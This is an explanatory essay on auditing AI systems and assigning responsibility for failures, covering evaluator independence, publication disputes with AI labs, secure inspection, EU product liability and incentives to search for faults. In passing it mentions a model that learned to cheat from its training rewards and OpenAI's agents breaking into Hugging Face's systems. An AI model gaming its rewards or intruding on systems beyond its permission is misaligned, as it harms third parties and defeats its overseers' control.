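The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman has criticised evaluators' ties to the industry. Such ties are easy to find. Miles Brundage, who heads the auditing institute AVERI, previously led policy research at OpenAI. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined.

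Charnock and colleagues reply that excluding everyone with past connections would be impractical because so few people have the necessary expertise. They prefer disclosure, rotation of evaluators and a waiting period before an evaluator can join the company or a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. These measures help with personal loyalties and future jobs, but not with an evaluation firm's need for its next contract.

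An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing who pays auditors can make their reports more accurate. Factories there chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues randomly selected some factories and assigned auditors to them at random. They paid these auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and measured some of the pollution again to check their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

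The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show the separate effect of where the money came from. It is also easier to remeasure pollution than to recheck a judgement about a model's behaviour. But a regulator could copy the design by charging every large developer a fee, choosing the evaluators itself and having a second team repeat part of the work.

### Who decides what to publish?

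Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". Two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) said both companies privately sought significant control over publication. The companies feared that reports would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would take what they learned to competitors.

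Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, gives the companies' replies. Anthropic said its previous evaluators chose their own methods and decided what to publish. When a firm is new to its models, Anthropic keeps a right to review and approve that firm's reports until it knows them better. OpenAI denied seeking a veto over entire reports. It said that it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can disclose when it has made large cuts. In the talks, both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but Anthropic's position with some evaluators seemed to have changed by 8 October.

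The dispute is hard to settle because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, the way a company rewards a model during training is commercially valuable, but it may also be the reason the model learned to cheat.

Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

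This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it may deprive Apollo of some of its best evidence, since staff often know things that nobody has written down. An evaluator under such a rule should treat an employee's remark as a clue and look for a log or document that supports it.

Some agreements might let a company withdraw before publication. Charnock and colleagues note that this could persuade more companies to take part but could also hide bad results. Suppose that four out of ten audits find a serious failure, and companies block three of those reports. The public then sees seven reports, only one of which describes a serious failure, and the industry looks much safer than it is. Requiring companies to register each audit before it starts would at least show how many reports were missing.

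### Access without evidence

Another objection to the companies' promises is that evaluators may have access to offices and systems and still learn nothing useful, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, notes widespread questions about the state of the science and the field's independence.

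Inspectors with independence, legal powers and an office on site can still fail to pursue a lead, as happened at Wells Fargo. The OCC had examiners stationed at the bank, where employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts that customers had not requested. In 2010 the examiners knew of about 700 whistleblower complaints about staff gaming the sales incentives, and asked a senior manager about them. In 2017 the OCC's own review found no evidence that they had then investigated the root cause. By that time regulators had fined the bank for opening about two million accounts that customers might not have authorised.

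An audit can also make a bad system look safe. In 2022 Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu used the term "audit-washing" for audits that give false assurance because they are badly designed or lack clear standards. A common worry is that a company will use a narrow audit to make a broad claim. In 2021 HireVue, which sells hiring software, promoted an outside audit as evidence that its assessments were fair. Alex Engler, then at Brookings, objected that the audit had examined only one use and had not covered the facial analysis that critics had attacked.

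Defenders of embedded evaluation mostly acknowledge this danger. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter describes embedded evaluation as a complement to other oversight, not a replacement. A good report would list the systems the evaluators examined, the leads they had no time to pursue, and the requests the company refused, so that readers could see how little a reassuring conclusion might cover.

### Protecting secrets during an inspection

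Companies have legitimate reasons to limit what information they share with outsiders. A leak could help a competitor or a hacker, or expose private facts about a hospital's patients. The usual safeguards let an inspector see sensitive material but limit what they can take away, and each safeguard makes some failures harder to find.

In a reading room, the inspector reads documents or code on a secured computer and can't remove copies. American courts use this arrangement for source code in patent cases, with a log of every inspection. The European Central Bank requires banks to give its inspectors a lockable office and read-only access to relevant systems. A reading room works well for inspecting a few important documents, but the inspector can't easily use their own software there or ask an outside colleague to check a puzzling result.

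If the company controls the log or reviews the inspector's notes, it can also learn what the inspector suspects. The Commission can order a company to switch off such logging, but a private evaluator has to negotiate for this. A neutral third party could keep the log and open it only if someone suspected a leak.

*Secure computing environments.* An inspector can't read millions of transcripts in a reading room, but can run a program on a protected computer that holds the data. A reviewer checks the results before they leave the computer. Medical researchers already use patient records this way. An auditor of the sepsis alert could calculate how many cases it caught on each ward without taking away any patient's file.

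These environments take time to set up, and the auditor may have to wait for approval of every new tool and result. They can also hide rare failures, because many don't release figures about very small groups in case a reader recognises the people concerned. If the alert missed sepsis in all four dialysis patients on a ward, the auditor might not be able to export that result. The auditor therefore needs permission to see results for small groups inside the environment, and a confidential way to report them to the regulator.

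The hospital can also replace each patient's name with a code that is the same in every record. The auditor can then follow one patient from the first blood test to the final diagnosis. The auditor can't ask patients about unclear records, so the hospital should keep the list matching codes to names and contact patients on the auditor's behalf.

Redacting secrets from the published report limits the inspector less, but readers lose some of the evidence. Charnock and colleagues note that METR's wider report on several developers left out some supporting context without marking each omission. A better rule would require the report to mark every cut visibly and give a general reason, such as "security" or "personal data", while the regulator keeps the complete version.

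Reuters describes two further measures under discussion. Company employees would watch the evaluators at work, and evaluators could not work at two AI companies at once. Staff may speak less freely about a problem when a colleague is listening. Experts are few, so limiting each to one company at a time would leave fewer for the others and prevent experts from comparing competitors. A waiting period before evaluators can take a job with a competitor would protect secrets with less harm to inspections, because evaluators could still inspect more than one company.

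## Who answers for a failure once it has been found?

Finding a failure does not settle who must repair it or pay for the harm. Chandrasekaran and colleagues distinguish attribution, identifying whose act or omission caused the failure, from accountability, the duty to answer for it. The party that caused a failure can be different from the party accountable for it.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board attributed the crash to several causes. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and Uber supervised its drivers poorly. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded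 guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

### Tracing a failure to a party

Suppose the hospital's sepsis alert gives an elderly patient a low score, nurses start treatment hours late, and her kidneys fail. Any of several parties might have contributed, and the evidence for each one's role would be in different records.

| Party | Possible contribution | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
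| Data collector | Left out the ward that kept paper charts | A request for data from every ward, and a delivery with almost none from that one |
| Builder | Used billing codes to decide who had sepsis | Cleaning code and design notes |
| Provider | Released the alert despite a report of missed cases | A test report dated before the release |
| Deployer | Ignored advice to discard scores from the first hour | The instructions, and the hospital's own settings |
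| End user | Dismissed a correct alert | Pager records and the log of scores |
| Adversary | Corrupted the training records | Access logs, and changes made to the data after collection |

An auditor needs the contracts and specifications as well as the logs, because logs record what each party did but not what it had agreed to do. If the hospital had asked for electronic records only, the data collector did its job and the missing ward was the hospital's mistake.

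An auditor with access to the pipeline can also test each suspected cause. The auditor retrains the alert on labels that doctors have checked, then scores the patient again. Training involves random numbers, so the auditor repeats this several times. If most of the retrained copies give her a high score, the billing codes contributed to the failure. The auditor can then go back to the old labels, add the missing ward and repeat the test. The results may show that either correction alone would have been enough, or that both were needed. In either case, no experiment can establish that the builder was, say, 60% to blame, so a court or regulator has to decide what each party owed the patient.

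Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that end users can be responsible too, for instance by trying to steal a model through repeated queries or feeding it inputs designed to fool it. The technical evidence against such users was often weak in 2021. One way to detect theft compares the distances between a user's queries, but it fails when the thief queries the model with realistic public data. Researchers had tested few detectors of hostile inputs against attackers who adapt to them.

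The survey also suggests that detecting unusual inputs could help hold the people who submit them accountable. This would often be unfair. The test results of a patient with a rare blood disorder are an unusual input, but the nurse who enters them has done nothing wrong. It would be better to ask who decided to use the alert on patients unlike those in its training data.

### What an affected person can demand

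End users are also the people a failure harms. In the EU, anyone with grounds to believe that a company has broken the AI Act can complain to a national authority. The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to a decision. Data-protection law gives complainants more, because the authority must investigate as far as is appropriate and report the outcome, and the complainant can take the authority to court if it does nothing.

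People can also ask for an explanation of some automated decisions. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. In 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of how the credit-scoring company had used their personal data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the explanation involves trade secrets, the company has to show them to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

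The AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on a high-risk system for a decision that seriously affects someone, even if a person makes the final choice. The right covers listed uses such as hiring and credit, so it probably would not help a patient whose sepsis alert counts as a medical device. Because the high-risk rules have been postponed, the right may also have little effect until December 2027.

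An explanation of one person's result rarely exposes an unknown failure. A rejected applicant might learn that a gap in her employment lowered her score, but not that the tool rejects far more women than men. A regulator that receives many complaints can request the explanations for all of them and look for a pattern.

### When the user misuses the system

Companies often blame the user, sometimes correctly. Under EU law, whether the company is responsible depends largely on what it could reasonably have foreseen. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) gives the examples of machine operators losing concentration and the way children behave.

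In 2019 a driver in Key Largo, Florida, was using Tesla's Autopilot when he dropped his phone and reached for it, with his foot on the accelerator. The car ran through a junction and struck two people beside a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a jury held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and awarded a further $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla.

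A European court applying the new directive would divide the compensation differently. If it found the car defective, Tesla would owe the victims the full amount, because a third party's mistake does not reduce a manufacturer's liability. Nor does a hacker's attack, if it exploits a weakness that made the product defective. Tesla could then try to recover some of the money from the driver under national law. The court can reduce the compensation only if the injured people were themselves at fault, for example by neglecting to install a safety update.

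A regulator's findings also limit what a company can call unforeseeable. Now that NHTSA has published its comparison of hundreds of Autopilot crashes, no carmaker could plausibly claim that it could not have foreseen drivers would stop paying attention.

Blame is harder to assign when a user deliberately misuses a system. A user who spends hours defeating a chatbot's safeguards seems more to blame than one who gets dangerous instructions just by asking. But if a known trick defeats the safeguards in minutes, the company has left a predictable weakness in place.

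American regulators have become more reluctant to blame the company. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) imposed an order on Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce detailed fake product reviews. The FTC set the order aside on 22 December 2025, concluding that its case had unduly burdened AI innovation (Ensor and Feldman, 2026, *What Businesses Offering AI Should Expect From The FTC*). Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* interprets this as a sign that the agency will require evidence of consumer harm before it treats a product with both lawful and unlawful uses as unfair.

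### What a regulator's finding sets in motion

A regulator can often order a repair before anyone has established who is responsible for the failure. Under the AI Act, a national authority that finds that a risky system breaks the rules must order the relevant company to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall retrieves the system from its users or disables it. If the company does not act, the authority can restrict or ban the system.

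A software recall may be just an update, as it was for Autopilot. The regulator then has to check that the update works, which is why NHTSA opened a second inquiry.

Some failures lie in how a company obtained its data, and no update can fix those. Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever and used its customers' pictures to develop facial-recognition technology, which it sold to other businesses. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had deceived users about this and had kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. According to JOLT Digest, the settlement required the company to destroy the models and algorithms it had developed with deceptively obtained photos. MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms* adds that the company had to report on its compliance a year later, and that the FTC would publish the report.

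Deleting a model stops a company from profiting from data it should not have used. It can also destroy evidence that an investigator could use to reproduce a failure or an injured person could use to prove a claim. A regulator could avoid this by having a third party keep a sealed copy for use only in legal proceedings. Deletion orders may be becoming rarer. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* reported that the FTC's 2026 settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match Group Americas required no deletion and no payment.

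A regulator's finding may also help people sue. Everalbum's successor, Paravision, settled a class action over the same photos in February 2021, a few weeks after the FTC announced its proposed settlement, according to Weil's *FTC orders destruction of algorithms created from unlawfully acquired data*. A finding's weight in court depends on the area of law. In EU competition cases, a court must accept a final ruling by its own country's competition authority as proof that the company broke the law. In product liability cases, a court must consider a recall but can't presume that the product was defective based on the recall alone.

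That rule seems sensible, because companies would hesitate to recall products if every recall counted as an admission. But if the regulator has established that the product broke a mandatory safety rule, the injured person can use the evidence to have the product presumed defective.

### Liability for a failure nobody knew about

Under EU product liability law, a manufacturer must compensate people harmed by a defective product even if it was careful. A company therefore can't avoid liability just by arguing that it did nothing wrong because nobody knew about the failure. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, explicitly extends this rule to software, including AI systems. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026.

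Older products remain under the 1985 law. But if an update or continued learning substantially changes a system, the directive treats it as a new product from that moment. A sepsis alert sold in 2025 and substantially changed in 2027 could come under the new rules.

Each country has to write the directive into its own law. Germany's parliament did so in October 2026, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) notes that Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December. People there may have to rely on the older law until parliament acts.

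#### Who counts as the manufacturer

The company that develops an AI system is its manufacturer, and so is a company that sells the system under its own name. An organisation that builds a system for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, which could include a public hospital that made its own sepsis alert.

A hospital that buys an alert is usually not the manufacturer, but it can become one by changing the alert substantially without the supplier's consent. Retraining a model on local patients, as hospitals do with the second version of Epic's sepsis model, would probably not make the hospital a manufacturer if the supplier designed the product to be retrained. Adapting an adult alert for newborns might. In either case, the hospital can still be liable for negligence under national law.

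If several manufacturers are liable, the patient can claim the whole amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost. She does not have to work out whether the software company's code or another firm's component made the alert fail. A company cannot use a contract with her to escape this liability.

#### Proving the defect

The patient has to prove that the alert was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. If a product is meant to prevent harm, the court must consider any failure to do so. The preamble gives the example of a smoke alarm, and a sepsis alert has a similar purpose. A warning in the manual can't by itself make a defective product safe. But the patient can't prove that the alert was defective just by pointing to the release of a better version.

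Her main difficulty is that the company holds most of the evidence. Once she has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose what is relevant, and may require it to compile and explain the material. She can't use this power for a general search of the company's files. The court will presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The company does not disclose the evidence it has to disclose.
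- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. A missing log can count, if the law required the product to be able to keep one.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

Even after disclosure, the case may be too complex for a claimant to prove. If she shows that a defect is likely and that proving it would be excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect. The same applies to the link between the defect and her injury. The European Union names machine learning in the preamble as a source of such difficulty, and does not expect claimants to explain how an AI system works. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

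These rules make claims easier, but the patient still has to suspect the alert. Many patients will never learn that a model scored them.

#### The defence of undiscoverable defects

Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The 1985 law contained a similar defence, so courts have already settled some of its limits.

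The manufacturer's own ignorance is irrelevant. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that the test is the objective state of knowledge, according to *Commission v UK*, a summary by the British Institute of International and Comparative Law. Under *Commission v United Kingdom (Judgment)*, this includes the most advanced knowledge from any industry, provided that it was accessible.

To illustrate accessibility, the court's adviser contrasted an American study in an international journal with one in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal. Mondaq points out that online search and translation have since made almost any journal accessible. A manufacturer's problem now is finding the reliable results among thousands of papers.

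A manufacturer may know that a kind of defect exists without being able to tell which of its products have it. This happened in a 2001 English case described in BIICL's *A and Others v National Blood Authority and another*. Patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some blood carried the infection, but there was no screening test until 1989. The judge ruled that the defence covers only unknown risks, so the blood authority was liable for infected blood once the risk was known, even though it could not identify the infected bags. Later English judges have disagreed with other parts of the ruling, and it does not bind courts in the EU.

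If EU courts follow this reasoning, the defence could apply only to a type of failure that was unknown to everyone. It will not protect an owner that knew about a failure and did not tell the regulator, or one whose system had a known type of failure that nobody had looked for there.

The result may depend on how broadly a court defines the type of error. Language models are known to make mistakes, and if that makes every chatbot error a known risk, the defence is almost worthless to chatbot companies. If a court requires earlier evidence of the same mistake about the same drug, nearly every error counts as unknown. An intermediate definition, such as "gives wrong doses to patients with kidney disease", would be more useful because a company could have tested for it.

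Countries can also remove the defence. Finland and Luxembourg did so under the old law, and the new directive lets countries keep such rules or introduce them for particular types of product.

### How a public audit changes the defence

Suppose a regulator publishes an audit in March 2028 showing that a sepsis alert misreads results from a new laboratory analyser. From then on, the failure is part of accessible knowledge. A competitor that releases an alert with the same fault in April can't claim that nobody could have discovered it.

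The audit may also affect alerts already in use. The directive refers to knowledge at the time of release "or" while the product was within the manufacturer's control, so a company might argue that it need only show ignorance at release. The preamble does not settle the question, because one passage mentions only the period of control and another also mentions the time of release. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. If the period of control is what counts, companies have to keep up with new findings, and a company that could have sent a repair in April would have no defence for an injury in June.

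If the regulator keeps the audit confidential, the audited company knows about the fault but its competitors may not, and they could still use the defence. A regulator that wants to protect patients can publish the type of failure without the company's secrets.

If an audit found nothing, the manufacturer might argue that nobody could have found the defect, since skilled inspectors with access to the whole pipeline missed it. This argument would be fairly strong if the inspectors had examined how the alert handled laboratory data, but weak if they had checked only for bias between men and women. The auditor's record of what it tested could therefore decide the case, which gives companies a reason to want thorough audits.

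The directive does not specify whether a defect counts as discoverable when a new search method could find it but usually would not. The slice-discovery tool Domino, for example, missed most of the badly served groups in its tests. A court would have to decide, and if it ruled that such defects are discoverable, each published auditing tool would raise the standard for every manufacturer.

A widely reported audit can also hurt injured people who delay suing. They have three years from when they knew, or reasonably should have known, about the harm, the defect and the company responsible. Publication could start that period for people who had not realised that a model was involved. The right to sue normally ends ten years after the product's release, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

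### Harm that the directive leaves out

People can claim compensation under the directive for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. They cannot claim for financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy alone. The Dutch families whom the tax administration wrongly treated as fraudsters would have had to use other laws. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses caused by its AI agent, and the directive would not change that.

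It also does not compensate companies, so Hugging Face could not have used it after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service, which may exclude models that are still in testing. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that some members of the European Parliament believe the recent incidents have exposed gaps in the protection of people and businesses.

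In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue when someone's fault in developing or using AI causes harm, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules in October 2026. One Green member, Kim van Sparrentak, wants them to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already has a full set of rules. But the AI Act gives injured people no right to compensation, so it can't replace a liability law.

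### The regulator and the owner as players in a game

Liability and fines also affect how hard an owner looks for failures. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe the relationship as a game in which each party pursues its own goals. In their example, the regulator moves first and sets limits on unfairness and privacy risk. The owner chooses its own targets and asks two builders to compete for the work. Each builder decides how to meet the targets without seeing the other's plans, and the owner picks one of the models. The regulator then measures the result and can fine the owner in proportion to how far the model misses the limit, or reward the owner for doing better. The game repeats, so the regulator can revise its rules.

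The survey does not assign values to the outcomes or solve the game. A proportional fine also requires something to measure, such as a gap between two groups, and regulators cannot set a limit for a failure that nobody has described.

A simpler version leaves out the builders and considers only whether the owner should pay for a search. Assume that the search would find any failure, that repairs are free, and that the owner cares only about penalties. The search pays for itself only if:

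cost of search < (chance a failure exists) × (chance of inspection) × (chance the inspector finds it) × (penalty)

Suppose, for illustration, that these chances are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5. Their product is 0.01, so an owner that does nothing has a 1% chance of paying a penalty. A €2 million search is then worthwhile only if the penalty exceeds €200 million.

Few companies face fines as large as €200 million. The AI Act caps fines for most breaches at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so only a company with a turnover of at least €6.7 billion could be fined that much.

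The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Penalty at which the search pays |
|---|---|
| No change | €200 million |
| The chance of inspection rises from 0.1 to 0.5 | €40 million |
| Users have a separate 30% chance of exposing the failure | About €30 million |
| The owner's search finds only 60% of failures, and a repair costs €3 million | About €390 million |

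In this example, a good complaints system is slightly more effective than a fivefold increase in inspections, and it would probably cost the regulator less. The regulator would still need inspections to find failures that users can't notice.

The model leaves out other reasons to search. Owners may have to compensate victims, may lose customers, and may not want to hurt anyone. The model also treats the chance of inspection as fixed, although a regulator can inspect companies more often when it suspects them. Nobody knows the chance that an undiscovered failure exists, so an owner can assume it is low and persuade itself that a search is unnecessary.

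### Reasons to stay ignorant

Many laws punish a company more severely for hiding a danger than for failing to notice it. This is fair, but it can discourage companies from looking. Suppose a failure would cost €3 million to repair, and the penalty is €40 million if the company didn't notice it but €100 million if the company concealed it. If there is a failure and the chance of getting caught is 5%, a company that doesn't know about it can expect to lose €2 million. A company that finds it must either pay €3 million for the repair or conceal it and expect to lose €5 million. Both options are worse than not knowing, so the company would refuse even a free search.

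Companies may also avoid writing down what their staff already suspect. General Motors took more than a decade to recall cars with an ignition switch that could shut off the engine and disable the airbags. In a 2008 presentation, the company told staff to avoid words such as "defect" and "safety" in their documents. A later internal investigation found that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. An auditor who depends on development records would find little at such a company.

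The law can make ignorance less attractive by judging a company on what a competent search would have found. The development risk defence already works this way, because a manufacturer gains nothing by not reading the research. Regulators can do the same by requiring companies to search and fining those that don't. In the example above, if the owner faced the €100 million penalty whether or not it had looked, it would expect to lose €5 million by staying ignorant, so it would prefer to find the failure and pay for the repair.

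### Leniency for owners that report themselves

An owner that finds a failure after its product has caused harm can't avoid a penalty by repairing the product. It may report the failure if the reduced fine for reporting is smaller than the penalty it expects for keeping quiet. With a 5% chance of getting caught and a penalty of €200 million, the expected penalty is €10 million, so the regulator would have to offer a discount of more than 95%. If more frequent inspections raised the chance to 25%, a discount of just over 75% would be enough. Leniency therefore works best alongside frequent inspections.

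Under a US Environmental Protection Agency policy, a company that finds a violation through its own systematic audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly can avoid the entire punitive part of the fine. It may still have to give up any money it saved by breaking the rules, and the policy excludes violations that caused serious harm.

Evidence on the policy is mixed. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found in 2004 that companies mostly reported minor violations, such as paperwork errors. In 2011, Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found that companies improved their compliance and environmental performance after reporting violations. Those companies may have been more conscientious to begin with, so the study is weaker evidence that leniency would change a company that wants to hide something.

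The AI Act lets authorities setting a fine consider whether the company reported its own breach, but it doesn't specify a discount for doing so. The company's lawyers therefore can't easily judge whether the reduction would justify admitting the breach. Publishing a set discount would help. Regulators could also borrow from competition law, which gives full immunity to the first member of a cartel to confess. If the software company and the hospital both knew about a fault in the sepsis alert, each would have a reason to report it before the other did. But they might also stop sharing information about faults with each other.

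### Protection for owners that accept an audit

Some companies want legal protection in return for letting auditors in. A regulator could agree not to fine a company for failures that an audit uncovers if the company repairs them by a deadline. This removes one reason to obstruct the auditor, and the public gains a repair it might not otherwise have had. The promise should not cover failures that the company had concealed.

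Keeping the findings secret from injured people is harder to justify. American federal courts generally do not let a claimant use a later repair as proof that a product was defective, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make repairs. The claimant can still use other evidence of the defect. A similarly narrow rule for audits could exclude the company's decision to accept a recommendation but leave the underlying test results available as evidence.

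Immunity from claims would go further. If an auditor missed a defect in an alert, a patient harmed by it would receive no compensation. EU countries can't grant this immunity from claims under the Product Liability Directive, which prohibits national laws that limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, but they can still reduce fines.
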